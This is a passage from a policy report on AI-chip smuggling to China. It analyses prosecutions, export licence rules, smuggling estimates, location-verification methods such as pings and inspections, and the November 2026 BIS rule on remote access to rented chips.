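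In this case, a Commerce Department officer did inspect the servers that the buyer was supposedly storing, in December 2025. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and Sun had helped set up dummies in their place and lied to the officer. The dummies carried serial-number labels from genuine machines. The inspection failed because labels can be moved from one machine to another, a problem that the technical methods in "Verifying where AI chips are after sale" are meant to solve.

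| Case | Value | Status in November 2026 | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | $160 million, some of it stopped | Hsu and his company convicted on guilty pleas | The buyer's business and source of money |
| Lui | More than $300 million alleged | Charged | The end user named in the documents |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive | The buyer's capacity to use the goods, and the physical inspection |

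In one of the smaller prosecutions, the Justice Department charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in March 2026 with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to ship to China through Thailand, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026).

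In all three large cases, the goods went, or would have gone, through a company with no obvious way to use them. A large data centre is much harder for a customer to fake than a certificate.

### Could the Thai buyer have used the servers?

The buyer in the Super Micro case was OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. US officials say the servers OBON bought would have needed 100 megawatts of data-centre space, which it didn't have.

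A seller could have made a similar estimate from the value of the orders. One of Lui's purchase orders lists 27 servers with H100 GPUs for about $7.6 million. NVIDIA's specification for its own eight-GPU H100 server gives a maximum power draw of about 10.2 kilowatts. The last row of the table adds an assumed fifth to the power draw for cooling and other equipment.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
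|---|---|---|
| Price of a server | $7.6 million ÷ 27 | $281,000 |
| Servers ordered | $2.5 billion ÷ $281,000 | about 8,900 |
| Power for the servers | 8,900 × 10.2 kW | about 91 MW |
| Power for the whole site | 91 MW × 1.2 | about 109 MW |

This is close to the officials' figure. The estimate does not depend much on the server model. The indictment also covers newer B200 chips, whose servers cost more but use more power. At an assumed $500,000 and 14.3 kilowatts each, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 servers, and the site needs about 86 megawatts. The $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China would have needed about 22 megawatts at the H100 price.

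According to Engadget, the AI data centres running in Thailand have a total capacity of a few hundred megawatts. If the total was 300 megawatts, OBON would have needed capacity equal to about a third of that. A new company that had built so much would have been well known in the industry, and the seller could have asked for the address, the lease and the electricity contract.

NVIDIA rejects this reasoning. A spokesperson said that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America and "not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company added that start-ups can use servers as collateral to raise money for data-centre space. NVIDIA says it has followed the rules, and nobody has accused it of helping smugglers.

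A young company may order equipment before its building is finished, since chips can take months to arrive. A seller that refused every customer without an operating data centre would therefore turn away many honest ones. But a red flag under BIS guidance is a reason to ask questions, and a start-up with a real plan would have documents to answer them. Lenders would want to see much the same documents before accepting servers as security. A growth plan also becomes a weaker explanation for missing capacity as time passes. By the end of 2025 OBON had been ordering for up to two years, so some of the capacity should have existed.

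For the check to work, the seller also has to add up everything the customer has received and compare the total with the capacity the customer can show at that point. A first order of $100 million would have bought about 355 servers, which need a little over 4 megawatts, and a start-up could plausibly rent that much capacity. Each later order might look just as reasonable if staff assessed it separately.

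Super Micro was in the best position to make this check, because it had OBON's orders. But prosecutors accuse one of its founders and a sales manager of running the scheme and deceiving its compliance staff. That is a good reason for a second company to check independently. NVIDIA could have done so if Super Micro had told it who the servers were for. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he never got a straight answer about how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia without serving customers in China.

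### Where the buyer's parent company is

A seller also has to find out who owns the data centre. If the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, the seller needs a licence for advanced AI chips wherever the buyer will install them. A sale to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company may therefore need a licence even if the same sale to a Malaysian company would not.

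BIS introduced this headquarters test on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, absorbed the test for the most powerful chips. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, and some exporters then asked whether the headquarters test still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, says it had not. The agency's non-enforcement policy covers only buyers whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside these places. Genuine data-centre operators that already have such chips may keep using and servicing them until BIS says otherwise.

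The headquarters test is simpler in some ways than the suspended 50% ownership rule. The seller does not have to add up the stakes of several listed owners, and the test applies even if the parent is not on any list. But the seller still has to trace ownership to the top company, which is hard if a holding company in the middle is registered somewhere that keeps owners' names private. A front company with a local owner on paper would also pass the test.

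The headquarters test also concerns the company that receives the chips. If a Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent buys servers and rents them to a Chinese AI developer, the test alone does not require a licence for the sale. BIS addressed that kind of remote use in its November 2026 rule, which the section "Checking who uses rented AI chips" covers.

### Licences for H200-class chips in China

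The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licences for exports to China of chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse these licences.

To qualify, a chip needs a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. By NVIDIA's published figures, an H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A B200's TPP is about 36,000, well over the limit.

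The exporter must also meet conditions about supply, use and security:

- Exports to China must not delay orders from US customers or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- The total processing performance exported to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers in the same product.
- The chips must not be for military or weapons use, and nobody barred for those reasons may have remote access to them.
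- The recipient must describe its KYC procedures and physical security.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.

For example, a company that had shipped 400,000 of a chip to US customers could apply to send up to 200,000 to China. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no stake in the exporter or the recipient. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must go to the United States before the policy allows them to go to China.

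The laboratory test is the only one of these conditions that an outsider has to verify before each shipment. It confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, which addresses the kind of deception that foundries face. The three smuggling cases were about who would receive the servers and where, not about false performance figures. On those points, BIS relies mainly on the exporter's certification, and the exporter relies on what the Chinese recipient says about its tenants and security. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts by any method it considers appropriate, but checking a tenant list inside a Chinese data centre would be difficult without the operator's help.

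The policy also treats the same company differently depending on where it wants the chips. BIS will consider a Chinese cloud company's application for H200s on its merits if they are for a data centre in China, but if they are for one in Malaysia, the headquarters test applies and BIS still presumes refusal. This may discourage Chinese companies from setting up large sites abroad, but it steers some of the chips to China, where US officials have the least access.

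The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to produce about 100 more applications a year. A legal supply of H200s could reduce the profit from smuggling them, but it would not help buyers who want B200s or cannot meet the end-use conditions.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the court cases give only a rough minimum. Lui's purchase order works out at about $35,000 per GPU, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. At that price, the $160 million in Operation Gatekeeper, the $300 million in the Lui case and the $510 million in the Super Micro case come to about 28,000 GPUs. That figure includes chips investigators stopped and relies on two sets of allegations no court has tested. If all $2.5 billion worth of OBON's servers went to China, the total would be about 84,000.

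The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the total smuggled by the end of 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Both are modelled ranges, and they differ largely because they measure different things. CNAS estimated the number of chips smuggled in one year. Epoch AI estimated cumulative computing power, counting a B200 as about 2.3 H100s based on its TPP. Suppose smugglers moved 140,000 H100-class chips in 2024, then another 70,000 H100-class chips and 70,000 B200s in 2025. The total would be 280,000 chips but about 370,000 H100-equivalents, which is within Epoch AI's range. The two estimates could therefore both be right, although the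 top of Epoch AI's range would require much more smuggling in 2025 than the CNAS median for 2024.

The ranges are wide because the available evidence is indirect. An analyst can compare the number of chips that went to countries such as Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore with the number that data centres there could hold. This is the OBON calculation for a whole region, and it will overstate smuggling if many of the chips are in storage or in new buildings that the analyst has missed. An analyst can also look for chips in China through resellers' advertisements, tenders and construction plans. Bloomberg found plans for dozens of data centres in western China that could house 115,000 restricted NVIDIA processors, and its sources say US officials now believe that China has already smuggled in at least that many. Companies may not manage to buy all the chips they plan for, and this method also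 misses chips that buyers keep quiet about.

If prosecutors are right, buyers in China were willing to pay for hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers through intermediaries. NVIDIA plays down this demand. It told Bloomberg that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle NVIDIA hardware, and said after Lui's arrest that smuggling is "a losing proposition".

The roughly 28,000 GPUs in the three cases would be about 2% to 10% of the total, based on Epoch AI's range. Because this share is low, the methods described in the indictments may not be typical, since they come only from cases that investigators found. The low share does not by itself show that sellers' checks are poor, because nobody knows how many smugglers those checks turned away.

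## Verifying where AI chips are after sale

A data centre that bought AI chips a year ago should still have them, whereas a factory that has used up its hydrogen peroxide can show an inspector only paperwork and empty drums. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, runs for years, and has its own serial number and secret digital key. It is also usually connected to a network, so someone on another continent can verify its identity.

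Outsiders can sometimes detect networked chips remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that in October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of NVIDIA's restricted B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Lava found them through NVIDIA's monitoring software, which outsiders can often reach and which doesn't always require a password. But Lava could not determine the machines' physical location.

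### Visits and hidden trackers

In the traditional check, BIS analysts pick out high-risk shipments, and export control officers then visit the buyers to account for the goods and check how they are being used (Commerce Department OIG, 2026).

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few officers to check where chips are after sale. It makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods, and one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. That region includes Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which all feature in the smuggling cases. IAPS proposes that exporters hire private auditors to make random visits. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, and no accreditation system exists yet.

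Inspectors also have to check more than serial-number labels, because the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried them. An inspector could have each chip sign a random number with its secret key, which a dummy cannot do. Inspectors do not need to test every chip. If a site has replaced a tenth of its chips with dummies, an inspector who tests 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.9³⁰). But the inspector has to choose the chips, and the site must not get enough warning to borrow real ones.

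Video inspections are cheaper, but a dishonest operator can stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage (Avellar, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Inventory records are cheaper still, and an operator can update them every day, but can also easily leave a stolen server on the list.

US authorities have also hidden location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to an August 2025 Reuters report that cited two people with direct knowledge of the tactic (described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). A tracker works while the chips are switched off in a lorry or warehouse, when network checks can't reach them. But it follows the packaging rather than the chip, and officials must suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it.

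### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Ping-based location verification, also called delay-based verification, uses the time a message takes to travel:

1. A "landmark", which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which proves which chip replied, and notes how long the round trip took.

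The signal had to travel to the chip and back, so the chip's distance *d* from the landmark cannot be more than half the round-trip time *t* multiplied by the signal's speed *v*:

*d* ≤ *v* · *t* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km away. This rules out Hainan, in southern China, which is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. Hainan would still be ruled out if a smuggler built a radio link that worked at the full speed of light, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

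The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables take indirect routes and routers delay messages. The chip also takes time to calculate its signature, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. These delays matter a great deal near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was not across the border. Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location, since it must be within range of all of them.

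A chip's owner can delay its reply to a ping but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. Suppose a chip 200 km away could answer in 2 milliseconds, and its owner adds another 8. The upper limit on the chip's distance grows from 200 km to 1,000 km, which is less informative but still correct. A smuggler in China can therefore make a chip's location look uncertain, but cannot use delay to make it appear to be in Malaysia. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that heavy tampering might produce a range covering the whole globe, which regulators could treat as a warning. Network congestion also delays replies, so a landmark server should ping many times and use the fastest reply.

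GPS is more precise than delay-based methods, but its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and people can fake them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged delay-based methods the most promising for that reason, and also found them precise enough for export controls.

All of this assumes that only the chip has its secret key. If a smuggler copied the key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could sign the replies while the chip ran in China. James Petrie, a computer security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA's key is on the chip and very hard to remove, though a well-equipped attacker might try. Since each chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the attack for every chip, whereas a leak from the manufacturer could expose many keys at once.

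In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by features of its hardware instead of by keys, because they see a serious risk that someone could extract the keys. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

Estimates of the cost of a ping system differ. IAPS's paper says it would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The use of rented cloud servers may explain part of the gap, and an early demonstration with H100 chips used Google's. Even the highest estimate would be $12.50 per chip a year if spread over a million chips.

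### CSET's comparison of the methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the available methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy.

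| Category | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Meets all four criteria |
| Mail-in inspections | Not secure enough |
| Video inspections | Not secure enough |
| Inventory management tools | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation: pings | Meets all four criteria |
| Geolocation: GPS | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation: the networks a chip connects to | Not secure enough |

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what inspections and pings would cost in each and how many diverted chips they would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, probably because most of a ping system's cost is fixed. Checking every chip daily costs little more than checking it once a year, whereas every extra inspection requires another trip.

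The ten million scenarios show that the result holds across the range of assumptions the researchers tried, but they are not independent evidence because they all come from the same model. Uncertainty about the scale of smuggling probably affects the comparison less than the totals, since when smuggling increases, there are more smuggled chips for both methods to find.

Feldgoise said that pings have serious limitations. By forcing smugglers to spend money on evading the checks, they would deter some, but he thinks nobody can know how many. He doesn't expect enforcement to stop smuggling completely. The aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings, and a chip in the wrong place is a lead that somebody still has to investigate.

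CSET therefore recommends a ping system with a small number of physical inspections. Avellar similarly suggests starting with pings, then doing a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Physical inspections would also cover chips that cannot respond to pings, such as those in storage or at a secure site with no outside connection.

### What a chip registry would add

A landmark can only measure the chips that reply. Detecting a missing chip requires a list of the chips that should have replied, with each one's owner and authorised location. IAPS suggested combining pings with a central registry of this kind.

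The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed a step towards a chip registry. BIS would use its existing powers to require notification of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Investigators who recovered a smuggled chip could then look up its last registered owner instead of sending trace requests to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller in turn. *Report Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* describes the idea as widely discussed but little researched, particularly on its feasibility and precedents.

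A registry would also let officials follow up on chips that stop responding. Suppose, hypothetically, that it lists a million exported chips and that every diverted chip fails the check, as do 2% of the others because they are in storage, under repair or on a slow network. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that diversion was below 0.5%, based on recent court cases. If 0.5% of the chips were diverted, officials would get 5,000 real alarms and 19,900 false ones, so one alarm in five would be real. If 5% were diverted, nearly three in four would be real. Both shares are far higher than in the earlier example of screening DNA orders, where about one alarm in 1,100 was real. Many chips are also kept at the same site, so one visit could resolve hundreds of alarms.

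The registry would be only as accurate as the reports it received. A front company could register its chips properly, report no resale, and disappear. Its chips would fail the next check, but officials would still have to find the people behind the company.

### The Chip Security Act

In March 2024 BIS had no plan to require location tracking for chips. Its head at the time, Alan Estevez, said "There's no technological silver bullet out there" and that a method would have to be workable before BIS could require it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). Congress has since taken up the idea in the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Members of both parties introduced a House version the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet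 Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department could choose from site inspections, company attestations and pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland says the version for the defence bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the department accepted an inventory tool alone, exporters could comply with a method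 that CSET considers insecure.

The committee's text also allows "periodic" on-site audits and gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects to both provisions. Rehman argues that audits must be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support that argument. However, the department could still require surprise visits, since "periodic" doesn't rule them out.

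### NVIDIA's own software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

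NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, which can help verify where chips are, began as an optional service for data centres that wanted to monitor their own machines. According to NVIDIA, a program on the customer's server sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service, which also checks each GPU's identity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays.

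On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. NVIDIA will also inspect some sites after delivery, and BIS can use the software's results in its own audits.

The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA says tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries, so the software covers at most about 1% of them, although the larger figure may include GPUs that export controls don't cover. The company has not announced any penalty for customers who fail to install the software. Smugglers presumably won't install it, so the requirement will catch them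 only if NVIDIA follows up on the customers it never hears from.

### Backdoors, privacy and foreign buyers

Critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for a built-in way to read encrypted messages. In July 2025 Beijing summoned NVIDIA's representatives over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including location tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that adding them would be a bad idea.

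Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a chip answers a location ping by signing a number, which reveals nothing about the data the chip is processing or even its exact address. Fleet Intelligence collects considerably more, including power use and temperature, so a customer could reasonably accept pings and still object to the software.

The Chip Security Act would still let manufacturers add kill switches voluntarily, although supporters say it bans them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* makes that claim, but the text it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions.

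Critics also worry that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to an American company and buy from Huawei instead. Supporters reply that BIS could allow more exports to countries with a smuggling problem if it could check where the chips went. Both effects are plausible, but neither side has measured how many sales would be lost or gained. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, which left buyers of the most powerful chips with few alternatives. NVIDIA's decision to require foreign neoclouds to use its software suggests that it now thinks it can keep those customers, or that it is more worried about Congress than about losing them.

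Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that location alone does not show whether a GPU in the right place is training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

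## Checking who uses rented AI chips

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour. Customers log in over the internet, upload data and programs, and download the results, while the hardware stays in the data centre. A ping can therefore show that a chip is still in Malaysia while the person using it is in Shanghai.

In early 2026, a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners could buy 1,000 NVIDIA H100s without a US licence and rent them all to a Chinese AI developer that needed a licence to buy its own. This required no smuggling or forged documents, and a seller that checked the Malaysian company would have found that its data centre and owners were genuine.

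National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the list of chip importers as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China, and that operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Import figures alone cannot separate this business from smuggling, because chips arrive in Malaysia in the same way whether they are for a Chinese tenant or for a trader who will send them on to China.

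A data-centre operator is better placed to check its customers than a chemical distributor is. The customer keeps coming back, and the operator can see how many chips each account uses and who pays for them. It can also cut off a customer that turns out to have lied. But it often cannot see what the customer is computing.

### Two earlier proposals

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers, as banks do. The checks would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time to cover developers of the most advanced models but not other customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that this could be more precise than restricting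 chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large AI training runs. According to the National Law Review, the proposal would have covered US resellers as well as direct providers, and included free trials. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defined powerful models of concern to include those that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical or biological weapons, even if the developer had added safeguards.

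The department had not finalised the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the proposal's reporting requirement for AI training. A January 2021 order had called for the identity checks. Even if finalised, the rule would not have covered the Malaysian company in the example, because the company is neither an American cloud provider nor a reseller for one.

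### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS addressed the problem by regulating the hardware. Its interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50), took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that statement as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

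Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Restricted companies are those that the headquarters test covers, and aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips in question. Several data centres count as one if they are "linked", even if only digitally, which means that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

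The rule also applies when a restricted company uses an intermediary. For example, a Singaporean firm with Singaporean owners might rent the chips and train a model for a Chinese client. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers customers that train models for a restricted company, take part in the training or provide the company with models. A data centre may therefore have to ask its customers about their own clients.

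BIS expects chip sellers to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, and be able to produce it, even if they have noticed no red flag. The checks must cover any "direct or indirect ownership or control" of the data centre's customers by people in the restricted countries. This wording sets no minimum stake, whereas US banks look for owners of 25% and the suspended Affiliates Rule uses 50%. The National Law Review says BIS wanted to stop companies escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

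If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows the chips are for a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the red flag first. A data centre operator that has never asked who owns its customers therefore creates the same problem for the seller as one that is hiding that information. Without the presumption, an operator that wanted more chips would have a reason not to ask.

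The rule also covers customers an operator takes on after the chips are delivered. If an operator begins to provide restricted companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original purchase, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

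Operators that already had restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies but has no licence when the period ends.

The rule makes an exception for computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks videos or products for users. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so the operator needs some way to tell which kind its customer is running. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks performed. Katten also found that the exception conflicts with a statement in the rule's introduction that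 operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days. In late November BIS posted reporting instructions for companies that want to use the rule's exclusions, and warned that they might change.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without triggering it. The January 2024 proposal would have required customer checks in that case.

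### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by that gives 757.96, so a data centre passes the threshold when restricted companies have access to 758 H100s. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers, as the National Law Review's estimates show:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
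| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers, which would cost about $27 million at the price in Greg Lui's purchase order and draw a little over 1 megawatt with cooling. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but a much smaller site can now require a licence.

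WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much, but that limit applied to chips shipped to a customer in a year. The new threshold applies to what restricted companies can use at a data centre, regardless of when the chips arrived.

Whether customers exceed the threshold depends on whose computing power the operator adds together. Suppose a data centre rents 400 H100s to a company in Singapore and another 400 to a company in Thailand, and both companies have the same Chinese parent. Each company has access to about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have access to about 12.7 million, which is over the threshold.

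Law firms describe the test in slightly different words. Some refer to computing power for "companies" with restricted headquarters or parents, others to computing power for "a company". Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group. These readings give different results:

| Customers with 400 H100s each | All restricted customers together | Each corporate group | Each company alone |
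|---|---|---|---|
| Two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent | Over | Over | Under |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies | Over | Under | Under |
| One Chinese company and one Malaysian-owned company | Under | Under | Under |

The plural wording favours the first reading, in which all restricted customers count together, and a cautious operator would use it. Counting each company alone would let a parent escape the rule by registering another subsidiary. But if all restricted customers count together, 95 Chinese start-ups renting one eight-chip H100 server each would put a data centre over the limit. The operator would therefore have to research the ownership of customers far too small to be a concern individually. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how customers are counted towards it as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

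### Licences for five more destinations

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This applies whatever the data centre plans to do with the chips. The alleged routes in the Lui and Super Micro cases ran through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Under the new rule, an official would have reviewed such sales first. The review would still depend partly on the buyer's documents, which prosecutors say were false in the Lui case.

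Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence. Instead, their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report identifying the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, and the chips' model, quantity and TPP, according to the National Law Review. These reports would give BIS part of the chip registry that CNAS proposed. But the remote-access control applies to US companies too, so an American cloud company in Malaysia needs a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted customers.

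BIS can add more countries. It has also threatened import restrictions and other measures against governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Officials could use those figures to repeat the OBON calculation, which compares the chips a company has bought with the electricity it uses.

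Under the same rule, a foundry can no longer rely on a low transistor count to show that a chip is unrestricted if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, one of these five countries or certain others. The designer generally needs approved or authorised status.

### Whether BIS can regulate a service

For years, BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because a cloud provider sends its customer no goods, software or technology. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

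BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government control foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by the time BIS issued its rule. WilmerHale infers that BIS had thought it needed the extra power, and says it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

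BIS answers in the rule that the control is "a logical extension of existing controls". This is a good argument when applied to new sales, because export rules have long required licences for otherwise unrestricted goods based on their intended use. A seller that ships 2,000 chips to a data centre for a Chinese tenant is still exporting chips, so BIS does not have to claim that the rental itself is an export.

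The argument is weaker for chips that an operator already has. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use as well as a change in who holds it. On that reading, a new rental contract can be a transfer even though the machines stay where they are. But cloud companies were also taking on new customers in 2009, when BIS said their service was outside the rules. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the result as a licence requirement based on services that companies provide with the goods. The 90-day deadline is even harder to justify because, as WilmerHale notes, the rule does not identify the prohibition that these operators would need a licence to overcome.

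A court may not settle this soon, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most of the ordinary judicial review of agency rules. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers.

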